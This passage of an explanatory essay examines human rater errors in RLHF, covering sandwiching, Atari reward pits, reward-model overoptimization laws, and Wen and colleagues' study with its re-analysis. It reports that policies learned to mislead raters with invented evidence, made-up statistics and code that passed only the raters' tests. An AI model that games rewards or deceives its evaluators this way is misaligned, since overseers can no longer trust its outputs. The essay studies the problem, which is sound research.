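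On HH-RLHF, this method detected the missing criterion without knowing which comparisons used it. The outputs explained 89% of the estimated variation in reward in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% in the combined data. Another version of the method estimates a probability for each of several reward levels, so each response can be scored by the bottom 1% of its distribution. With this scoring, the harmful response scored higher on 13.4% of the jailbreaks, down from 25.1% with a standard reward model, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. These figures measure the reward model's choices, not the behavior of a chatbot trained on it. A developer still has to decide how much weight to give the most critical raters.

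Ghafouri and colleagues want to test whether raters have a preference at all before pooling or representing it. A method that fits a separate reward to each rater will learn nothing useful from someone who scores greetings at random. The wide distributions in the previous method are ambiguous in the same way, because they could describe two groups with firm opposite views or one group whose members keep changing their minds. However, people may have to construct their preferences about unfamiliar or difficult questions, so a strict test that discards unstable answers could remove the comparisons that involve hard value judgments, even if the average of those answers would have been informative.

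Asking the same people again would help to separate these explanations. Suppose that 60% of comparisons favor A:

| What could lie behind the 60–40 split | Same rater repeats her choice | After a rewording that keeps the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| All raters slightly prefer A and choose with random error | 52% of the time | The split stays the same |
| Two groups have firm, opposite preferences | 100% of the time | The split stays the same, with the same people on each side |
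| Raters have no preference and the wording sways them | 52% of the time | The split shifts or disappears |

Two different raters would agree 52% of the time in all three cases, so agreement between raters can't show which case applies. Pooling makes the most sense in the first case, keeping preferences separate in the second, and asking a better question or using no label in the third. Real data probably contains all three, in proportions that vary with the subject. Among the 44 PRISM cases, every inconsistency about greetings and similar pleasantries looked like a non-attitude, while none of those about values did. But the researchers considered the type of content when they classified the cases, so this pattern is only weak evidence.

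Most preference datasets lack the planned repeats and rewordings that this test needs. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 project. But repetition won't catch a rater who consistently applies a different criterion. To find such a rater, a developer would have to vary the outputs and the instructions, or ask raters how they understood the question.

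## Why tasks that are hard to specify expose rater errors

Developers rely on human comparisons mostly for tasks that nobody can write a program to score. These tasks seem a natural place to look for rater errors, because raters do much of their work on them. But errors are also harder to prove without a scoring program, because there may be no reference standard to check the raters' judgments against.

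### Why hard tasks should produce more errors

When a task has a score, researchers usually replace the rater with a synthetic oracle, which removes human error from the experiment. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues point out in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* that people get tired or distracted, misunderstand the task, and take anywhere from seconds to minutes to answer. Kaufmann and colleagues still want researchers to use synthetic oracles, because they make experiments cheap and comparisons between methods fair. But RLHF is most useful for tasks that have no score, and developers can't build an oracle for those.

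Researchers may see few rater errors on a task that has a score. In the video game Pong, for example, a rater only has to notice whether the ball gets past a paddle.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) contrasts games with real tasks such as answering emails, writing software or running a business. Success at these tasks depends on what the user intends, and a surprising output may be either a brilliant solution or a way of exploiting a flaw in the setup. People may also be unable to judge an outcome directly because it is very technical, like machine code, too complex, like a company's computer network, or slow to show its effects, like a new gene introduced into an ecosystem. A wrong output can then look right, so raters are likely to make more errors, and more of those errors are likely to favor whatever looks good.

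### Hard to specify and hard to judge

A task can be hard to specify and still be easy to judge. Leike and colleagues assume that for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. For example, a computer may need a very long time to find a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once, but it can check a proposed route quickly. A backflip is hard to define in terms of a robot's joint positions, but most people can recognize one.

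Judging an answer is sometimes no easier than producing it. For example, to judge a bare "yes" or "no", a rater has to work out the answer herself. Leike and colleagues think judging becomes easier if the answer comes with an explanation, but the experiments with persuasive advisers described earlier suggest that an explanation can also mislead.

| Task | Can a program or answer key score it? | Can a rater judge it at a glance? |
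|---|---|---|
| Winning a point in Pong | Yes | Yes |
| Answering questions about a long story | Yes | No |
| Doing a backflip | No | Usually, if the robot completes it |
| Writing a research paper | No | No |

Rater errors are probably common for both the story and the research paper, but only the story has a ready standard for counting them. The backflip is harder to judge while the robot is still learning, because the rater has to compare two failed attempts. That may be one reason the students in Cheng and colleagues' experiment disagreed with the experts' reward function on nearly 40% of pairs.

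### The missing standard

The main objection to looking for errors in hard tasks is that a goal nobody can write down gives no standard for counting them. How many errors a study finds depends on more than how many there are:

errors found = comparisons × error rate × share of errors that the researchers can recognize

Suppose raters make 1,000 comparisons on a simple game and get 5% wrong. The game's score reveals every error, so the researchers find all 50. On a harder task, raters get 30% of 1,000 comparisons wrong, but the researchers can recognize only one error in ten, so they find only 30 of the 300. Those 30 are probably the most obvious errors, so they may not be representative of the rest.

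Researchers can get around the objection if they have information the raters lack, such as a hidden score, an expert's knowledge or a better view of the result.

### Hiding a known score

Christiano and colleagues compared human raters with an oracle on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, hiding the true reward from the policy.

For each robot task, raters supplied 700 comparisons, while the oracle supplied 350, 700 or 1,400 in different runs. Human comparisons were typically between half as efficient as the oracle's and equally efficient. By the earlier formula for flips, half the efficiency corresponds to flipping about 15% of answers. On most of the Atari games, human comparisons often did only as well as 40% fewer oracle comparisons, which corresponds to flipping about 11%. These estimates are rough, because the formula applies to close pairs and assumes that people differ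 from the oracle only by flipping answers.

People did better than the oracle on two tasks. In one, a four-legged robot called Ant had to move to the right. Raters were told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to help it learn. The true reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful.

The other was Enduro, a racing game where the player has to overtake other cars. A policy that moves at random rarely overtakes, so it gets little guidance from the score. Raters tended to reward any progress toward passing another car, which gave the policy something to learn from. The oracle labels a pair of clips a tie if neither earns any points, so by its standard some of these helpful choices were errors.

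Training on human comparisons did worst on Q\*bert, in which the player hops around a pyramid of blocks to change their color. The policy never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), a blog post about the same experiments, says that the system failed to work at all on Q\*bert and Breakout.

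The design probably prevented some errors that would occur in ordinary use. The robot tasks normally penalize large joint torques, but the researchers removed this penalty because raters can't see torques in a video. They also gave contractors a fairly precise description of what to look for in each task, such as how far the center of the robot moved to the right, and asked them to play each Atari game for five minutes before judging it. Each human result comes from a single run, and one of the researchers supplied the comparisons for two of the robot tasks.

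### Four causes of failure

A policy can score badly even if its raters made no mistakes. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tried to separate four possible causes:

- The reward model fits the comparisons poorly.
- The policy fails to maximize the learned reward.
- The rater mislabels some pairs.
- The rater wants something other than a high score.

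The experiments used nine Atari games, including three in which a policy has to explore for a long time before it earns any reward. The policy began by imitating an expert player, then learned from up to 6,800 comparisons of clips lasting about 1.7 seconds. In most runs the comparisons came from a synthetic oracle, and in the rest they came from contractors with no background in reinforcement learning.

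Any failure in the oracle's runs must come from the reward model or the policy. To check the reward model, the researchers plotted learned reward against true reward over short and long stretches of play. A perfect reward model would put all the points on a straight line. In most games, the reward learned from the oracle matched the true reward reasonably well, particularly over long stretches, so they ruled out a poor fit as the general explanation for the failures.

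If the learned reward is accurate and the score is still low, the policy is probably the problem, but errors in the policy and the reward model can be hard to separate. In Seaquest, the player controls a submarine that must surface for air. A policy that learned from the oracle's comparisons scored about 500, while one that learned from the true reward scored 12,400. The policy trained on comparisons never learned to surface, because the penalty for ending a game was smaller than what it gained from the extra time shooting enemies. The reward model also contributed to the low score by undervaluing diver rescues, which earn far more than shooting, because a comparison doesn't record how much better one option is than the other.

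The researchers compared the contractors' runs with the oracle's to look for human causes. Results were similar in most games, but the contractors' runs did better in Beamrider and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game with few rewards.

They then made the oracle mislabel pairs at various rates. The contractors mislabeled 5 to 10% of pairs, and at those rates the oracle's mistakes did little harm in most games but considerable harm in Montezuma's Revenge. Random mistakes can therefore explain part of the poor result in that game, but probably not the results in Breakout and Pong.

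A game with few rewards might be so sensitive to rater errors because the errors can outnumber the informative comparisons. Suppose 1% of clips contain a reward. Among 6,800 random pairs, only about 135 have a reward in exactly one clip. If the rater wrongly prefers one clip in 5% of the remaining pairs, she makes over 330 mistakes, more than twice the number of informative comparisons. The mistakes partly cancel out, but there is little correct data to outweigh the rest.

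In Breakout and Pong, the raters seem to have cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the learned reward sometimes made it worthwhile to drop the ball and get an easy hit when play restarted. In Montezuma's Revenge, the rater penalized deaths, which the game's score does not, and the policy became passive.

Raters also tried to guide the policy's exploration by preferring clips in which it seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. Their comparisons instead created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", places where the policy could keep collecting learned reward by repeating the same useless behavior. The raters who rewarded progress in Enduro had done much the same thing with a better result. Preferring promising behavior helps if the behavior leads to the goal, but it can trap the policy if repeating that behavior earns as much reward as moving on.

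The experiment found both random mistakes and differences in what people wanted, even though a program could score every game. Researchers therefore don't need a task that is impossible to specify to find these errors. But the hidden score is a debatable standard, because a player who doesn't want her character to die hasn't obviously misjudged the game. If the mistake rate of 5 to 10% includes every departure from the score, it includes comparisons in which the rater had a different goal.

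Raters and researchers can also want different things from text. Kaufmann and colleagues describe an experiment in which freelance raters chose among four texts, so guessing would have matched the researchers' choices 25% of the time. The raters agreed with the researchers 38% of the time on a sentiment task and 46% of the time on summaries. The researchers agreed with one another on only about 60% of a small sample, so their choices were not a precise standard.

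### Letting experts check

If no program can score a task, people who know more than the raters may be able to provide a standard for judging the answers. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) develops a 2021 proposal by the researcher Ajeya Cotra called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Ordinary participants try to get reliable work from the model without help from experts or anything experts have written. Once the participants are convinced they have succeeded, experts check the result and compare it with what the model does under expert supervision.

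In one of Cotra's examples, people with no clinical training would try to make a language model give only appropriate medical advice, and clinicians would then judge how well they had done. If the clinicians found problems with the advice, the cause could be the non-experts' judgments or the model's training. To count only rater errors, researchers can have ordinary raters and experts judge the same pairs of responses.

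Bowman and colleagues tested a simpler version. Participants could talk to a language model but not train it, and an answer key replaced the experts. Some participants answered specialized exam questions. Others had five minutes to answer questions about a story of about 5,000 words, which normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. The story questions are suitable for studying time pressure because most college-educated people could answer them given time to read the whole story.

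Working alone, participants got about 57% of the exam questions and 49% of the story questions right. With the model's help, they scored up to 36 percentage points higher than they had alone and about 10 points higher than the model. But each group had only five people, and the results leave out the best person in each. Without help, one got 84% of the exam questions right and the other got 89% of the story questions right. The researchers excluded them because sandwiching requires participants who lack something the model can provide. If the 57% and 49% are averages of the other four people in each group, including everyone would raise them to about 62% and 57%.

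*Confirmation bias* casts doubt on whether people were good at judging the model's answers. In a reanalysis of the exam data, participants who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to answer correctly. They may have given their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. This strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone without anyone detecting a mistake by the model, and it will help less as models come to know more than people do.

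The same paper reports a new trial in which 192 people answered two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71% after they talked to GPT-3.5, but the model alone was right 75% of the time. On average, the conversation multiplied the odds participants gave the model's original answer by about 4.5 when that answer was right and by about 2.2 when it was wrong. This pull toward wrong answers is a systematic error. Participants who first read the model's arguments for both answers did better when its original answer was wrong, though their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

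A trusted standard can also show whether raters make the same mistakes. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, a majority vote raised unaided raters' accuracy only from 75.1% to 80.6%. If five raters each had an independent 25% chance of error on every sentence, the majority would have been right about 90% of the time. The smaller gain suggests that many errors fell on the same sentences. Raters may have found these sentences especially hard or shared a misconception, and some of the reference labels may have been wrong.

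Jain and colleagues used single sentences because high-quality labels for whole responses were harder to collect. Researchers who need such labels as a standard may therefore choose simpler tasks. But a rater who correctly judges every sentence in an essay may still miss a contradiction between two of them or not notice that the essay omits the main point.

Experts make mistakes too, which distorts error rates measured against their judgments. Suppose ordinary raters get 20% of comparisons wrong, experts get 10% wrong, and their errors are independent. The two groups will disagree on 26% of pairs, which overstates the raters' error rate. If experts make the same mistakes as raters, the measured rate is too low. On questions of value or taste, there may be no experts to consult. Clinicians have shared standards for medical advice, but nobody has comparable authority over whether an answer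 should comfort someone or challenge them.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to people who can't fully specify what they want. A user without enough experience in software development works with a language model to produce a document. An expert who took no part in the work then judges how well it matches the user's intention. This tests more than factual knowledge, but the expert needs a reliable account of the intention. If the user was still unsure of the goal, the expert has to fill in the gaps, and a mismatch may show only that the expert filled them in differently from the user.

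### Long and open-ended work

Researchers can also judge open-ended work by looking for serious flaws. For *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three PhD-level social scientists assessed 280 outputs of AI-assisted research without knowing which version of the system had produced each one. Under their rubric, an output failed if it had a critical defect in feasibility, consistency, or the method's ability to support the conclusions. Critical defects are easier to define than good research, but a paper without them may still be unimportant or dull.

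The experts' average agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.67. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two experts would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.67 means they agreed on about 84% of judgments. By the earlier formula for agreement, each expert would be wrong about 9% of the time, or more if their similar training makes them overlook the same flaws.

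Researchers can also measure what raters miss by planting errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), 12 experts scored teaching videos, then scored them again after seeing an AI judge's scores and reasons. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong, but didn't tell them about the changes. If the AI's original scores were roughly right, the researchers can measure how often experts notice a changed score without knowing the exact correct score for each video.

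Researchers could test comparisons the same way, by inserting a flaw into an output and asking raters to compare the damaged version with the original. This would show how well raters detect the flaws that researchers think to insert, but unexpected flaws might be harder to notice.

The study also needed a standard for the unaltered scores, so a researcher set one after reviewing the experts' ratings, their discussion and the AI's comments. Since the AI's comments could have influenced this standard, the researchers also used the average of the experts' original ratings, without the highest and lowest, as a second standard. This average is independent of the AI, but it can't reveal a mistake that most of the experts made.

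With very long outputs, even experts may not have time to check everything. Leike and colleagues imagine training an AI system to write a fantasy novel. Assistants would summarize the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop, so the rater wouldn't have to read every draft in full. The assistants would have to cover everything that matters, because training could change any part of the novel that nobody checks. Leike and colleagues leave open whether the assistants' mistakes would add up or whether training could be designed to correct them.

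### Watching the result

When a task has neither a score nor an expert to judge the policy by, researchers can look at what the policy does. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, land upright and repeat. This took 900 comparisons in less than an hour, or at most four seconds per comparison. With 800 comparisons, they taught another robot to move forward on one leg. With about 1,300, they taught a policy in Enduro to drive alongside other cars instead of passing them, though changes in the background disrupted this behavior.

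Anyone watching the robot can see that it does a backflip, so the comparisons must have been good enough to teach it to do one. But the backflip doesn't show how many comparisons were wrong, since the robot might have learned the same behavior with 20% of the answers reversed. The researchers also made these comparisons themselves, so they knew exactly what they wanted. Contractors working from a short description might have made more errors.

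Watching works less well if the researcher sees only what the raters saw. For example, the flat video of the robot hand would have fooled the researcher too.

The BASALT competition, first held in 2021, used human comparisons to judge how well systems performed four tasks in the video game Minecraft: finding a cave, making a waterfall and taking a scenic picture of it, building a pen for animals, and building a house in the style of a village. Competitors received descriptions of the tasks in ordinary English and no reward function. People watched videos of two systems attempting the same task and chose the better one, and the organizers combined these choices into a ranking.

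The raters' choices were the measure of success, so a preference that most raters shared would have affected the ranking without appearing as an error. Some parts of the tasks can be checked independently of the raters. A program with access to the game could count the animals in a pen and check the fence for gaps, and researchers could compare the results with what the raters noticed. It would be much harder to write a program that decides whether a house suits its village or a picture of a waterfall is scenic.

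## Tasks that invite reward hacking

A researcher who checks a random sample of outputs sees mostly ordinary ones. But training makes high-scoring outputs more common, even when the reward model has scored them too highly, so a rare overrated output can become the policy's usual behavior. The risk is greatest on tasks where looking successful is easier than succeeding, such as arguing for an answer to a question about a long story.

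### How training finds errors that sampling misses

Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a trick, and the reward model scores every answer with the trick above every answer without it. A researcher who reads 100 random answers has about a 10% chance of seeing the trick. In best-of-n sampling, a system generates n answers and returns the one with the highest score. It returns an answer with the trick 63% of the time when n is 1,000 and 99% of the time when n is 5,000.

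Reinforcement learning can have an even stronger effect. If the trick adds 1 to an otherwise equal score and the KL penalty τ is 0.1, an ideally trained policy raises the odds of the trick by a factor of exp(1/0.1), or about 22,000. A trick that appeared in 0.1% of answers would then appear in about 96%. A real policy may fall short, since it can't learn a trick that never comes up during training.

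Reward hacking helps to find outputs that the reward model overrates, but not those it underrates. If the reward model underrates a good answer, the policy produces that answer less often, so the developer may never notice the mistake.

### Whose error is it?

Suppose a policy has learned to produce an output that the reward model scores highly but that is bad by the reference standard. To find the source of the error, a researcher can show the output to people under the same conditions as the original raters. If they reject it, the error is in the reward model, which gave a high score to something raters dislike. If they approve it, the reward model predicted their approval correctly, and the error is in the human judgments.

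*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction. One of the earlier cases it lists is a system trained to maximize ROUGE, a measure of how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. The system learned to write barely readable text, which people would reject. The robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object and the withdrawn GPT-4o update, which users liked, are cases of the other kind, where people approve of the flawed behavior.

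Wen and colleagues consider errors more harmful when people approve them, because people reject a bad output only if they recognize that it is bad. They also expect such errors to be harder for a policy to learn, because during training the policy receives the reward model's scores, not the judgments of the people who will check its work later.

The test can't always show whether a reward model learned an error from its raters. If people approve of the output, they would make the same mistake, but the reward model could still have developed the weakness without learning it from them. If they reject the output, the error may still have originated in their judgments. For example, if raters slightly overrate length in ordinary answers, a reward model may extend the pattern to answers so long that the same raters would reject them.

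### Frozen reward models

Ibarz and colleagues tested what happens when a policy trains against a fixed reward model in Atari games. After a successful run, they stopped updating the reward model and used it to train a new policy from scratch. The new policy did not do significantly better in any of the nine games than one trained alongside its reward model, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. As training went on, the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed.

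By the approve-or-reject test, the reward models were probably at fault, not human raters. The researchers took each frozen model from the "best seed", the best of several runs, but they ran each setup with human raters only once. The comparisons therefore almost certainly came from the synthetic oracle, which would have rejected the behavior that the frozen models rewarded.

Ibarz and colleagues trace the problem partly to timing. A comparison covers a whole clip of 25 steps and doesn't record which step earned the points. The learned reward matched the true reward less closely over short stretches of play than over long ones. A policy can exploit a reward that arrives at the wrong moment. For example, if a reward model gives the reward when the player approaches a key instead of when she picks it up, the policy may approach the key again and again.

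In the normal setup, the researchers updated the reward model every 100,000 steps with comparisons of recent clips, so a useless behavior began to lose comparisons once it became common. In some runs, game scores still fell for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when some labels were wrong. But the researchers found persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models.

Fresh comparisons can fix such a loophole only if raters recognize the behavior as bad. If they approve of it, each new batch of comparisons reinforces it. A hack that persists through many rounds of fresh comparisons is therefore more likely to reflect a rater error, provided the raters saw enough examples of it.

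### How much optimization is too much

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a policy can raise its score before its answers get worse. Human comparisons would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of human raters. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of these labels, optimized language models against the proxies, and tracked the gold score.

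The gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the results:

best-of-n sampling: gold score = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (α − β · ln d)

The starting policy has a gold score of 0. α describes how much optimization helps at first, and β describes how quickly the benefit fades and turns into harm. Both can depend on the proxy's size and the amount of data. The second formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

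For best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). If, for example, α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when d = 2. The KL divergence for best-of-n sampling is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so a developer reaches this peak by choosing the best of about 150 answers.

| Answers generated | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
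| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, increasing the number of answers from 150 to 60,000 would erase a third of the gain, even though the proxy score would keep rising. For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals β · d. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.72.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the harm, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same distance from their starting points, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. A KL penalty affected the gold score in much the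 same way as stopping early, though this result may depend on the training settings.

In this experiment, a falling gold score stands in for people rejecting the output. The gold model's labels are correct by definition, so the proxies caused the entire decline. Gao, Schulman and Hilton say the main limitation of their work is that it leaves out a second problem, the difference between the labels and what people want. With real raters, answers could keep winning comparisons after their true quality had begun to fall, and a developer who tracked only approval would then stop optimizing too late.

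The simplest explanation for a disappointing gold score is random noise. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then on average

gain in gold score = gain in proxy score × Var(gold) / [Var(gold) + Var(noise)]

When the variance of the noise is a quarter of the gold score's variance, a gain of 1 in the proxy score raises the gold score by 0.8 on average. Noise of this kind shrinks the gain but never turns it into a loss, so the observed decline must have another cause. The researchers mainly attribute the decline to features that correlate with quality in the training data but not in the unusual answers that optimization produces. In other experiments, they had seen policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

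They also calculated the benefit of collecting fresh comparisons. If a developer covers the same total distance in k equal rounds of reinforcement learning and trains a new reward model for each, the formula adds β · d · ln k to the final gold score. In the example above, two rounds would raise it from 1.36 to 2.30. They didn't test this prediction, which assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. It can't hold for an unlimited number of very short rounds.

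Later work found that overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard. The formula for reinforcement learning also fit these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for length did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse. Because GPT-4 replaced human judges, this study, like the earlier one, can't show how often people would approve the overoptimized answers.

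### An experiment with real raters

Wen and colleagues asked people to judge a policy's outputs before and after RLHF on two tasks that had a reference standard. One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). The policy had to choose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argue for its choice. A panel of three to five people with no time limit had determined the correct answer to each question.

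The other task used programming problems from the APPS dataset. Each problem had an average of 34 unit tests, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

The researchers tried three rewards:

- For the reading questions, a task-specific reward model learned from people's evaluations of answers and arguments. These people had worked without a time limit.
- A general reward model for the same questions learned from 38,716 comparisons by users of Chatbot Arena.
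- For programming, the policy earned a reward if its program passed the two easiest unit tests. In a pilot study, raters had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so this rule was meant to imitate them. It correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two people and 0.49 for the full set of tests.

The raters were 35 experienced readers hired through the freelance site Upwork and 10 students who knew Python. The researchers had trained a larger group and dropped people who were careless or often wrong. Raters had three minutes for a reading question, with the full passage available, and ten minutes for a program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more money for correct judgments. They didn't know whether an output was produced before or after RLHF, and none saw the same question twice.

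Each rater reported how confident they were that the output was correct, and the researchers counted any confidence above 50% as approval. They used 250 questions for each comparison.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
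| False positive rate, before and after RLHF | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

RLHF raised approval in all three settings but hardly improved correctness. With the task-specific reward, raters ended up less accurate than chance. The false positive rates cover only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a change in the mix of right and wrong answers can't explain their increase. Sampling produced about 100 such questions in each setting. If each output received one judgment, the margin of error for each increase is roughly 13 points either way.

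The raters seemed to try at least as hard after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on reading questions in both cases, and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds, compared with 540). Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setting, made more errors after RLHF, so the increase wasn't due to a few gullible people.

On the reading questions, the policy already invented evidence before RLHF, but this evidence was often irrelevant or contradicted its answer. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent, and some included made-up statistics that raters found convincing. On the programming task, wrong programs became harder to read and could pass every test a rater wrote. In one case, the program written before RLHF passed 58.3% of the full test suite but failed the rater's first test, while the program written after RLHF passed only 26.8% of the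 full suite but all of the rater's tests.

As a control, the researchers trained policies on the reference standard. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. But on the reading task, this reward depended only on the chosen answer, so the policy was not rewarded for arguing well. Its explanations were often unconvincing, which could have kept approval low whether or not the other rewards encouraged misleading arguments.

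The raters approved the wrong outputs, so by the approve-or-reject test they were at fault. But they had only three minutes, and the people whose evaluations trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit and might have rejected some of the arguments that fooled the raters. The experiment therefore shows that the final outputs misled hurried readers, but not that hurried readers' judgments had trained the reward model to prefer such outputs.

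### What the re-analysis found

Wen and colleagues presented their paper at ICLR 2025 and described their method as a standard RLHF pipeline. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll on the ICLR 2026 blog track, disputes that description. The three had planned to build on the experiment, but when they ran its code, the trained policy chose the same option, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

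Chandna and colleagues found that the code cut each passage to a few hundred tokens before giving it to the policy. They asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to determine the answer. It judged that 88.6% of the training passages and 86.4% of the validation passages did not. GPT-4o can misjudge, but it answered at least 92% of the questions correctly when given the full passages.

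This greatly limits what the policy could have learned. A policy that answered correctly whenever it had enough information, and guessed otherwise, would be right on only about 56% of questions, though it might do slightly better by using hints in the wording. Correctness had little room to improve, so the lack of improvement is weak evidence that RLHF favored persuasion over truth.

The reward models also never received the passage. Their input was only a question, two options, and the policy's answer and argument, so they could not check a quotation or a claim about the story. A table in the original paper's appendix lists these inputs without the passage. But it also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, although the policy received part of it, so a reader could easily think the passage was left out of both lists for brevity.

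Chandna and colleagues then repaired the setup that used the general reward model. They gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, which required Llama 3.1, a newer language model that can read longer texts. They also had the policy reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's prompt. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas it went from about 52% to about 50% in the original experiment. Their appendix reports a larger rise, from 36% to 70%, for accuracy measured over the course of training.

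To separate the effects of these changes, they kept the new model and prompts but shortened the policy's passages and withheld them from the reward model again. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the learned reward rose, so the result did not meet their definition of reward hacking. The missing information therefore explains most of the difference in accuracy. The older model or the prompts must also have contributed to the original pattern, although in their summary they attribute it to the missing information alone.

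This definition of reward hacking is also narrower than the original concern. If the learned reward rises while accuracy stays the same, the policy may still be getting better at defending wrong answers. Only human judgments could have shown whether it was, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. They also repaired only one of the three settings, because each run took eight large processors about three days. They expect the task-specific setting to have the same problem, since its reward model was also trained without the passages, but they have not tested this.

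In the programming task, the code cut off roughly 30 to 35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. This may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect, but they did not rerun the training.

Wen and colleagues replied that many common training tools shorten their inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may face the same limits. They had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. They see intention as a matter of degree, but still regard the misleading behavior as unintended.

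The reply is reasonable for some real training conditions, since raters often work from partial evidence. But a rater with three minutes can look up a quotation, while these reward models had no source to check one against. In the earlier debate experiments that the original study drew on, judges who couldn't read the whole story had a tool that verified quotations. The reply also doesn't solve the problem with the policy's own inputs, because a policy that can't find the right answer in them can't learn to give it, however good its supervision is.

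### What survives

The human judgments are still evidence about raters, despite the faults in the training code. People who could consult the full passage approved about two-thirds of the wrong answers produced after RLHF, so people with limited time can fail to reject answers that a policy has learned to make convincing. The reading results don't establish how often ordinary RLHF produces such answers, because the training gave the policy and the reward model so little chance to favor the truth.

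The programming result has held up better, though the researchers designed its reward to be incomplete. A policy rewarded for passing two easy tests gets no extra reward for handling the hard cases correctly, so raters who write similar tests will approve many of its mistakes. People who check code by running a few examples could realistically be fooled this way, but the reward came from a fixed rule, not from human comparisons.

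Chandna and colleagues agree that training on human feedback can reward models for misleading people, and they note that this has already happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback. But they object to treating the measured increases as typical of systems trained on paid raters' judgments.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern using different measures. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the evaluator's top rating, which the paper reports as a 48% increase. In the Marketplace test, the policy also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims, and true statements chosen to mislead. These results support the idea that satisfaction can rise while honesty falls. They are evidence of rater error only to the extent that the evaluator's ratings match the judgments of people in the same position.

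### Controls for a better experiment

In a sound experiment, researchers would first make sure that the policy can succeed. They could have people or a stronger model attempt the task with the same inputs the policy receives, and drop questions that can't be answered from those inputs. The reward model should get the same evidence as the raters it is supposed to imitate. If raters see only part of a passage, the researchers should say so and give the reward model the same part.

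The experiment should also train two reward models on the same pairs, one with labels from real raters and one with labels from a synthetic oracle that applies the reference standard. Researchers would then train a policy against each reward model and show people the bad outputs that the model scores highly.

| Labels used in training | People's verdict on the bad output | Most likely source of the error |
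|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Reject | The reward model |
| Oracle | Approve | The reward model, which favors something that people also overrate |
| Raters | Reject | The reward model, perhaps by exaggerating a mild bias among raters |
| Raters, and the output doesn't appear with oracle labels | Approve | The raters |

The last row needs several training runs with each set of labels, because a policy can learn a trick in one run and not in another by chance. Both policies should also have to explain their answers equally well. Otherwise, one might fool fewer people only because it argues badly, as may have happened in the original control.

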